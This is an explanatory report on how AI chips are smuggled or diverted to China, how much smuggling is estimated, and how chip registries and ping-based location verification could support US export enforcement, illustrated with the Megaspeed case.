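# Using chip location data to find stolen or missing AI chips and direct export enforcement

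## How AI chips go missing and what regulators can see

An AI chip is a high-performance processor for training and running AI models. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that smugglers want, and analysts use its H100 as the standard unit for counting them. They convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and software, so it understates what some chips can do, but analysts have not found a better one.

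Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces these export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts how the rules have changed several times. The first rules set limits on arithmetic speed and network bandwidth. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic speed as the restricted chips they replaced. Chinese customers bought roughly 237,000 of them before BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20, a much slower chip on paper, in China until April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it. The US government lifted that restriction three months later, and China then restricted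 H20 imports itself. An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre may therefore be lawful, depending on the model and when it arrived.

The controls also concern where the hardware goes much more than who benefits from it. Under the rules in force in the spring of 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia without breaking US law. The smuggling figures below exclude such rentals and count only chips that physically entered China.

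### From designer to data centre

Nvidia's chips are made outside the United States, and many never enter the country. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo install them in servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the channels through which they are sold. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, while others buy through a longer chain of distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with end customers. They work with resellers, which are smaller firms spread around the world, and the resellers find the data centre operators who will use the servers.

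Each of those sales is a chance to divert the chip illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two ways to do this at scale. In one, a smuggler registers a shell company in a third country, buys fairly small quantities from resellers there, and ships them to China. In the other, the smuggler sets up a working cloud company in a third country, buys large quantities directly from a server builder or chip designer, keeps some of the chips, and re-exports the rest. The second scheme is harder to investigate because the company has a real address and a plausible reason to want thousands of chips, and part of what it declares is true.

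Smugglers can ship chips using simple methods. Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabelled consignments as tea or toys. Some smugglers apparently do not even relabel their shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data for 2023 to 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million and went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

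Legal responsibility also weakens as chips move down the same chain. Once a distributor or reseller has sold a chip on, Nvidia and the server builder are responsible for what happens to it only if they had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert it. Under BIS guidance, a seller must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs and may not deliberately stay ignorant. Foreign resellers also remain liable under US law. But to prove a case against one, American officials may need company records held in another country, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that tracing custody there is practical without formal cooperation from that country's government.

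### Stolen, missing and diverted

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what location data can do.

On 29 August 2026, a truck collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. The pickup went as planned, and the truck was identified as a food transport company's. Investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County. The victim reported the theft to Oakland police two weeks later, and the police had announced no arrests by early November, according to ABC News's *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026).

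A diverted chip has gone to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. The owner is usually complicit, having bought the chip, often at full price, and then either moved it or sold it to someone who moved it.

A chip is missing when nobody can account for it at its expected location, meaning the site or country listed in its records. The cause may be theft, diversion, a lawful move that nobody recorded, or a typing error in a serial number. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that, by Bloomberg's figures, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. A chip can be stolen, missing and diverted at once, as the Oakland chips will be if the thieves sell them to a buyer in China.

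Most of the known losses are diversions by buyers rather than thefts. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Overhaul, a supply-chain risk management firm, has tracked more than $150 million in AI equipment cargo losses. *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (Tom's Hardware), citing an NBC News investigation, reports that thieves have taken over $100 million of "computing and related gear", a broader category, since June 2026. The two largest alleged diversions total about $4.2 billion at manufacturers' prices. The two theft figures may overlap, but even added together they equal about 6% of that.

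The real gap is probably wider. Theft victims call the police and their insurers, so most sizable thefts get counted. Diversion is easier to miss because the seller gets paid, the buyer gets the chips, and the only injured party is a government that may not know the chips have moved. One purchase order from a respectable-looking cloud company can also cover more servers than a gang could hijack in a year. Thieves may well be selling into the same Chinese market, where servers can fetch one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but nobody has yet shown that stolen cargo makes up a noticeable part of the supply.

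### How many chips

The most careful public estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would provide more computing power than all the chips China had bought legally or made at home.

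A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so one can estimate the number of smuggled chips at either point and check whether the two estimates agree.

Epoch AI's list of known diversion cases, drawn from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases range from a college student with six older chips to multi-billion-dollar schemes. Almost nine-tenths of the total comes from two entries, Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion in servers from Super Micro. Epoch AI treated these as separate cases, but in December 2026 US prosecutors alleged that the Super Micro defendants had been buying on behalf of Megaspeed, among others (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The list may therefore count some chips twice. In the extreme case,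 where every Megaspeed chip on the list was also a Super Micro chip, the total would drop to about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

Most of these allegations have not been through a court, and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI therefore marks the cases down. It lets the Super Micro figure vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, lets the Megaspeed figure fall anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips, and applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting. Then it scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. In outline:

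total smuggled = (quantity alleged × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

The last term, the detection rate, adds the most uncertainty. If 100,000 H100-equivalents were confirmed smuggled, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and a million at 10%. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, though a footnote in the same report puts the upper end at 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. The estimate draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, about 25% and 33%, because smuggling by purchase order is thought to resemble financial fraud more than drug running. Seizing a drug shipment reveals only that shipment, whereas catching a smuggler with an order book exposes years of earlier deals. That seems a fair argument for a higher detection rate than for narcotics, but it does little to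 show whether the rate is closer to 20% or 60%.

Estimates based on resale in China don't need a detection rate, but they rely on other unknowns. Selling US-controlled chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can call them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by a range for how many chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000, with a higher ceiling for the months of the H20 ban). It then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and don't use the open market.

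The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale estimate about 700,000, and their intervals overlap heavily. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two estimates share some evidence. Several cases appear in both databases, and the Super Micro servers may be some of the same ones that Financial Times reporters found on sale in China in 2025. Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the interval. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

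The two other public estimates come from CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. CNAS covered only 2024, using a model based on the two smuggling schemes described earlier, and its median estimate was about 140,000 chips. As a rough check, its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

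| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

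Each median falls well inside the others' intervals, but the three estimates share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, Epoch AI based the resale part of its model on the CNAS method, and all three draw on much the same newspaper investigations. They differ mostly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to several older chips, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

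ChinaTalk also provides the best example of how easily such estimates change. Before the Super Micro charges became public, its median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents. Afterwards it was 312,000. One indictment had raised the estimate by 30%, although the number of chips actually smuggled had not changed. A new case may mean that there is more smuggling than anyone thought, or that investigators have got better at finding it. An analyst who adds the case to the known total without changing the detection rate implicitly assumes the first explanation.

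Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the problem to an iceberg in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He said it "makes a big difference" whether 50% or 90% of the iceberg is below the waterline. Breaking up the known schemes would substantially reduce the trade if they are half of the problem, but much less if they are only a tenth.

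### How BIS finds cases now

In the same interview, Feldgoise said BIS currently uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary self-disclosures, and end-use checks, in which officials visit sites to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared and serve the declared purpose. These sources have contributed to a series of indictments, and reporters and prosecutors have between them exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. But each source tends to miss particular kinds of cases.

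A company exporting from the United States must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can read those filings alongside the quantities and end users on licence applications. Together, these records give a running total of what a customer has received, but not what it still has. They also depend on people describing shipments truthfully, since a search for Nvidia hardware will miss a consignment labelled as toys. This may be why C4ADS, which counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, found shipments worth millions of dollars in a trade worth billions. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

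Tips and self-disclosures depend on someone who knows about a diversion and is willing to report it. Companies that disclose their own violations tend to be those that were already trying to comply. Employees of a front company have little reason to come forward, so CNAS has urged Congress to pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties. Little public information is available about intelligence, but CNAS was still asking in 2025 for export enforcement to become a top collection priority, which suggests that it was not one.

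End-use checks are the most direct way available to verify where chips are, because an official inspects the site in person. They are also slow and expensive for a small agency, and each visit shows only what was there that day. Smugglers can prepare for a visit, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did by filling a site with dummy servers to fool inspectors.

BIS has no routine way to learn that a chip lawfully exported to a data centre in one country is now running in another. It finds out if documents contradict each other, if somebody talks, or if an inspector happens to visit the right building. Location data is meant to fill that gap. A system that checked chips after export would flag any chip outside its expected location, and BIS could then trace it back through the people who had handled it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen,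 concludes that such a system would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but non-trivial cost. It also warns that the system's shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention.

CNAS says the same location data could also be used to measure how much smuggling there is. Even an incomplete count of chips that had left their expected country would give analysts a better basis for estimates than a detection rate taken from tax evasion.

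## Records of where each chip should be

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not whether it should be there. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage and a risk* treats this as a reason not to track chips. A processor in a Singapore server would have the same coordinates whether it was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The criticism is fair if a system collects only locations. An investigator also needs records of the chip's expected location, owner and export authorisation. Even with those records, the objection partly holds, because they don't show whose software the chip is running.

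Physical inspections have the same requirement. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have a list of the chips that should be there. BIS has no such list for most sites.

### What the existing records leave out

A licence application describes a planned sale, and the exporter may ship fewer chips than the licence allows, or none. An export that needs no licence produces no application.

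The electronic export filing comes closer to the actual shipment, but it covers only goods leaving the United States. There is no such filing for a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia.

BIS's running totals also don't fall when a customer resells chips. If a company received 5,000 chips in 2024 and resold 2,000 of them in 2025, its total in BIS's files would still be 5,000.

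Commercial paperwork records more of each chip's journey. Sellers issue invoices, carriers issue waybills and tracking numbers, and warehouses write receiving reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors pick a random sample of chips and follow each one through these papers from the manufacturer to the final site, checking that names and quantities agree at each step. BIS already has legal authority to do this, but it is unclear how systematically it does so. The method suits direct sales by American companies better than foreign resales, and a competent forger can produce a full set of papers that agree. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

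The most useful record would be the data centre's own inventory, with the serial number of every device in every rack. US record-keeping rules don't generally require companies to keep one. However, Data Center Validated End Users, operators that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. These reports are BIS's closest equivalent to a list of current holdings, but they cover only operators that applied for the status, and the operators write them. A chip that leaves the day after one report could be gone for almost six months before the next is due.

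In a recent case, reporters knew a rack's serial number, manufacturer and current site but couldn't connect it to a sale. In November 2026 a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, submitted documents for a $14 million loan secured on a GB300 NVL72, a rack containing 72 Blackwell chips, and the documents included its serial number. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Gigabyte declined to name the rack's first customer. Three days later it said it was investigating whether it had shipped the rack to a client in Malaysia in 2025, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

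### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry is a database that links each chip's identifier to its owner and expected location. BIS could have used one to look up the Shanghai rack's first buyer itself. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the subject from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended combining a central registry with location checks. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy* observed that the idea had received much discussion but little research, and much of the design is still undecided. A working registry would probably need steps like the following.

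The chip designer makes the first entry when the chip leaves the factory. The entry needs an identifier that stays with the chip, and a printed serial number doesn't guarantee that. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. A safer entry would pair the serial number with a cryptographic key that can be used to verify the chip's identity, a process called attestation.

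The server builder then records which server the chip is in, and which rack the server is in if it has one. Later paperwork tends to count servers and racks, so without this record, a customs entry for ten servers can't be matched to the eighty chips inside them.

Next, the exporter enters the buyer, the destination site and the authorisation, which is either a licence number or the rule that makes a licence unnecessary. The entry stays open until the site operator scans the chips and confirms their arrival. Location checks that need a chip to answer a signal reveal little while the chip is in a crate, so the registry depends on these confirmations during shipping and storage.

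When an owner sells or moves a chip, it records the new site and any new owner before shipping, and the recipient confirms delivery. If the seller remains responsible until that confirmation arrives, it has a reason to follow up with a buyer who doesn't confirm. The software could also reject any transfer that needs a licence and doesn't have one.

The registry also has to be updated when chips fail. A faulty chip may go back to the manufacturer, which sends a replacement with a different identifier, so someone has to mark the old chip as returned and enter the new one. If a data centre with 10,000 chips replaces 2% of them in a year and nobody records the swaps, the registry will list 200 chips that are no longer there and omit their 200 replacements. Scrapped chips need more care, because a smuggler could declare a diverted chip scrapped. The registry could require an approved recycler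 to confirm the destruction, and it could keep the chip's entry permanently. Investigators would then have a very good lead if a chip recorded as destroyed later responded to a location check.

Missed updates can cause two opposite errors. If an owner lawfully moves a chip from Singapore to Malaysia and forgets to report it, the next check will wrongly flag the chip. But if the owner secretly sells the chip to a prohibited buyer nearby in Singapore, its measured location will still match the record and the check will pass. A short grace period for late entries would reduce false alarms. The registry would also need a permanent log of every change, so that owners can't secretly alter the history after BIS questions them.

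A registry would still rely on declarations, so a dishonest seller and buyer could confirm a false transfer between them. But their entry would place specific chips at a specific site, and a location check or an inspection could show whether the chips were there.

### Notifying BIS of transfers

In 2025, CNAS researchers proposed a simpler way to collect some of this information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. Companies would notify BIS whenever more than 100 items in export category 4A090 changed owner or location and the change involved a foreign place or entity. They would have to send the notice within a month of the transaction's start. BIS would store the notices in a database and use them to look for diversion.

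How many chips the threshold would let through depends on what counts as an item. Category 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain controlled chips. 100 single-chip boards contain 100 chips, 100 typical servers contain 800, and 100 NVL72 racks contain 7,200.

A threshold spares small customers the paperwork, but it would also help smugglers with shell companies, who could keep each purchase below the limit unless BIS added related purchases together. The rule would work better against a large cloud company, which would have to report any re-export or commit a second violation by hiding it. That second violation might be easier to prove than the smuggling. But servers can reach China by air in a day, so notices due within a month would be more useful for reconstructing a distribution network than for stopping a shipment.

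Notification also relies on each owner to report the next owner. To reduce non-compliance, CSET argues for giving the responsibility to a single body. That body would have to know and verify the intended location of every chip, even if the chip changed hands several times. It could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, but the choice is disputed.

A server may pass from its builder to a distributor, then a reseller, then a cloud company. If the duty to report passes with ownership, it ends up with the cloud company, which may be the firm diverting the chips. Under CSET's arrangement, someone with no stake in the diversion would notice that the record was out of date and would have to follow up.

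The central body would still learn about a resale in Jakarta mainly from the parties to it, and a foreign reseller might ignore its questions. Sales contracts could require buyers to report transfers, and manufacturers could refuse warranty service for chips with incomplete records. Those measures seem likely to work better on careless owners than on determined smugglers, but removing careless owners from the list of suspects would still help.

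### Reconciling Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the apparent 50,000-chip shortfall, shows what happens when investigators have totals but no registry. From its founding in 2023 through November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. That count came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarised Bloomberg's investigation. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, as Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

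The arithmetic is simple:

unexplained chips = chips imported − documented departures − chips found

50,000 = 136,000 − 0 − 86,000

The zero is the least reliable number. No public record shows chips leaving Megaspeed lawfully, but some may have left without a public record. Several explanations could account for some or all of the gap, and each would leave different records.

| Possible explanation | Records that would help confirm it or rule it out |
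|---|---|
| The chips were in storage, awaiting installation | Warehouse receiving reports and the serial numbers in each crate |
| They were at a data centre that Nvidia did not visit | Megaspeed's hosting contracts and the operator's inventory |
| Customs data counted them twice, for example after a move from Malaysia to Indonesia | Serial numbers on the invoices for both import entries |
| Someone made a mistake converting servers and racks into chips | The builder's parts list for each server |
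| Megaspeed returned faulty chips or lawfully sold some | Warranty returns, sales invoices and the new owner's inventory |
| Thieves took them | Police reports and insurance claims |
| Megaspeed or a later buyer diverted them to China | Re-export papers, carrier records, payments, or matching serial numbers at a Chinese site |

The storage explanation has some support. When BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024, they reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*, citing the New York Times, calls this unusual for an AI data centre and suggests that the servers might have been awaiting re-export. They might equally have been waiting for power or space. Only a later visit with the same list of serial numbers could show which explanation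 is right.

Nvidia has since said that it visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia "counted every one". However, Grunewald notes that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes a gap between Megaspeed's declared data centre capacity and the hardware it imported, which could mean that the extra hardware was in a warehouse or that it was diverted.

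The reported numbers of Blackwells also appear to conflict. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. Even if Nvidia found every older chip, its count of 86,000 must have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand in Megaspeed's data centres, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting posted on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Both figures could be right if the rest were in warehouses or if the figures come from different visits. A list of serial numbers, models and inspection dates would quickly show whether they conflict.

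Matching totals wouldn't be enough to clear Megaspeed, either. A company could replace diverted chips with others, or move the same servers between sites so that inspectors count them twice. If Nvidia has indeed counted every chip, the useful next step would be to give BIS the serial numbers to compare with the builders' shipping records.

The list would have to cover every supplier. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterward (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Epoch AI notes reports that Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, a server builder. Nvidia's sales records could be accurate and still miss such purchases, which is a good argument for a registry that all the builders must use.

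The published evidence doesn't show that Megaspeed ever owned the Shanghai rack. The data centre has links to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive), but Shuoyao describes its ties to the company as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Grunewald also cites a much larger allegation in The Information, based on two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how much of that overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice.

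The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips remains an allegation, which the company categorically denies. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings in that inquiry as of 1 December 2026, and most of the account came from unnamed officials. Prosecutors' December allegation that the Super Micro defendants bought on Megaspeed's behalf is more specific but also unproven. Nvidia's chief executive wrote in his 3 December testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. At the hearing, he accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

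### When a chip in China is lawful

Finding one of Megaspeed's Blackwells in Shanghai would be strong evidence of a violation, because shipping Blackwells to China has always required a US licence and there is little sign that anyone has received one. Finding an H200, an older model, would be weaker evidence, because the US government began allowing licensed H200 sales to China in December 2025. A lawful H200 and a smuggled one could now be running in neighbouring racks in Shanghai. A location check would give the same result for both, so the registry has to link each chip to its licence.

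Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. If all of them crossed the border, the number of licensed H200s on the mainland would rise about sixteenfold. A system that flagged every H200 in China would then flag hundreds of thousands of licensed chips, and the smuggled ones would be very hard to find among them.

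The same Shanghai data centre shows the difference between the models. A second company there, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 H200 servers and a server with Blackwell chips when it took out a loan in late 2025. The H200s probably had no licence, since the US had barely begun to allow H200 sales to China by then. But investigators would need to check the licence records and arrival dates to confirm this.

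A licence can also restrict who uses a chip and how. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes conditions on the H200 licences that include documenting downstream users and limiting resale and remote access. An owner could therefore break the terms without moving the chip, for instance by selling it to another company in the same building. The registry would need to record the permitted user and any restrictions as well as the site.

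Ownership can matter as much outside China. In early November 2026, Grunewald described the rules as generally allowing companies to rent chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. A chip could be in the Malaysian rack listed in the records and still be there illegally because of who owned the company it belonged to. Finding the real owner can be difficult. *Covert Compute*, the C4ADS report (Kondi, 2026), found a web of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. Nvidia maintains that Megaspeed is entirely owned and operated outside China.

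Export rules can change while a chip stays in the same place. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requiring licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A chip that reached one of those five countries without a licence may be lawful if it arrived in October but unlawful if it arrived in December. A registry therefore needs to record the date of each move and the authorisation that applied at the time, as well as the chip's latest address.

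## Measuring where a chip is

A registry entry only records where somebody said a chip would be. Researchers most often propose checking the entry remotely with ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply, and the delay gives the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

The technique is older than the export controls. According to IAPS, most versions come from cloud storage, where customers wanted to catch providers that moved their data abroad to save money. A chip smuggler has more to gain from cheating than a storage company does, so a version for chips needs stronger proof of which machine is replying.

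### From a timed reply to a distance

The check starts at a landmark server, a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature, which the landmark verifies with the matching public key. This attestation step ties a registry entry to a particular chip. According to Nvidia, the private key in Blackwell chips goes into the silicon at the factory, and neither the software nor the host server can read it.

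Most AI chips can't carry out this exchange alone, so in a detailed design from IAPS, an ordinary processor in the same server handles the network connection and passes along the signed messages.

The landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, known as the round-trip time or RTT. It uses its own clock for both, so the chip doesn't need an accurate one. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Since the signal has to reach the chip and come back:

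d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Here d is the straight-line distance from the landmark to the chip and v is the signal's speed. Every millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit. The outward and return routes may differ, and cables rarely run straight, but the round trip can't be shorter than 2d. The RTT also includes the time the chip spends signing, which makes the limit looser but still correct.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 ms:

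d ≤ 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in mainland China. A cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because nothing travels faster. The limit would then be 750 km, and the conclusion would be the same.

But the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away, well inside the circle. The Malaysian state of Johor is only about 20 km from central Singapore, so a reply would have to arrive within 0.2 ms to rule it out. A 5 ms reply wouldn't reveal that an owner had moved the chip to Johor without telling the registry.

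Showing that a chip is outside China is therefore much easier than finding out where it is. IAPS estimates that showing a chip is outside China would require at most several dozen landmarks worldwide. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy everywhere.

Each landmark gives a circle that the chip must be inside, so using several narrows the area to where the circles overlap. In the IAPS design, the first landmark to reach a chip gives the chip's network address to others near the claimed location. Each of them sends about 20 pings and keeps the shortest round-trip time, the one congestion affected least. The system repeats this process over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

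The landmarks can also calibrate the system by pinging each other. The real distances between them are known, so their ping times show how slow the local networks usually are. This allows delays to be converted into tighter distance limits than the formula gives. The calibration curve is set so that about 95% of the measured pairs fall within it, which makes the tighter limit a statistical estimate. An investigator would need to know which limit a result uses, because only the formula's limit rests on physics.

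### Why a slow reply doesn't prove distance

A reply can be slow even when the chip is nearby, because the signal may take an indirect route, wait in a queue at a busy router, or reach a server that is slow to respond. But a fast reply proves that the chip is near, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

Internet routes can be very indirect. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500. In the same paper, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are around nine times as far apart. By the formula, a chip with a 356 ms round trip could be up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this measurement can't rule out any location.

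IAPS also gives two examples that use real network delays to a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 ms, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. A chip in Shanghai, about 1,400 km from Osaka, has a one-way delay of 24.24 ms, which puts it only within 4,848 km. That larger circle includes Shanghai, Tokyo and most of East Asia. If the registry listed this second chip in Tokyo, BIS would know only that the measurement had not confirmed that location.

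A change in the delay is more informative than one slow reply. If a chip's replies to Osaka took 9 ms for months and then began taking 48 ms, either the chip moved or its network provider changed the route. The provider could help BIS find out which.

To confirm that a chip was in Shanghai, BIS would need a fast reply from the chip to a landmark near the city. A 2 ms reply would put the chip within 200 km of Shanghai. But a landmark in China would be much harder to protect than one in Japan, and IAPS treats placing landmarks in China as an unsolved security problem. Without them, ping-based checks can confirm that chips are where they should be, but can rarely pinpoint chips that have gone to China.

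### A hard case near the border

Northern Vietnam is much more difficult than Singapore. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the nearest point of the Chinese border. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online post, suggests using the distance to the border to set the longest acceptable reply time. For a landmark in Hanoi, that gives:

longest acceptable RTT = 2 × 130 / 200 = 1.3 ms

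If the reply were any slower, the circle would include some Chinese territory. The post uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which reduces the maximum reply time to about 0.9 ms.

Two servers in the same city can exchange messages within 1.3 ms if their networks connect locally. But according to the IAPS design, providers in regions with less developed networks may send domestic traffic through exchange points abroad. The chip's signing time also uses up part of the 1.3 ms. These delays could easily cause an honest data centre in Hanoi to fail the test.

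A landmark in Ho Chi Minh City couldn't show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, however fast the chip replied. The city is about 1,140 km from Hanoi but only about 890 km from Hainan, so any circle around it large enough to include Hanoi would also include part of China.

A landmark in Vinh, about 260 km south of Hanoi, would be more useful. Suppose a chip responds to a Hanoi landmark in 2 ms and to the Vinh landmark in 3.5 ms. It must then be within 200 km of Hanoi and 350 km of Vinh. The Hanoi circle includes a strip of the Chinese region of Guangxi, but that strip is more than 360 km from Vinh. The Vinh circle includes a bit of Hainan, but that is more than 200 km from Hanoi. The two measurements together therefore show that the chip is not in China, which neither could show alone.

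The example assumes a very direct connection, since a signal needs at least 2.6 ms for the round trip between Vinh and Hanoi. IAPS recommends placing more landmarks near the borders of restricted countries and connecting them directly to the chip owners' internet providers. Where that isn't enough, BIS would have to rely on inspections or another source of location data.

### Accuracy in tests

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested delay measurements on rented Nvidia chips using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices whose locations are public. For a B200, 168 of these devices placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The fastest reply took 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of the nearest device. For a V100, an older chip, 167 devices placed the machine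 within 270 km of its declared site. The nearest usable device was farther away, and the tightest limit from any single device was 298 km.

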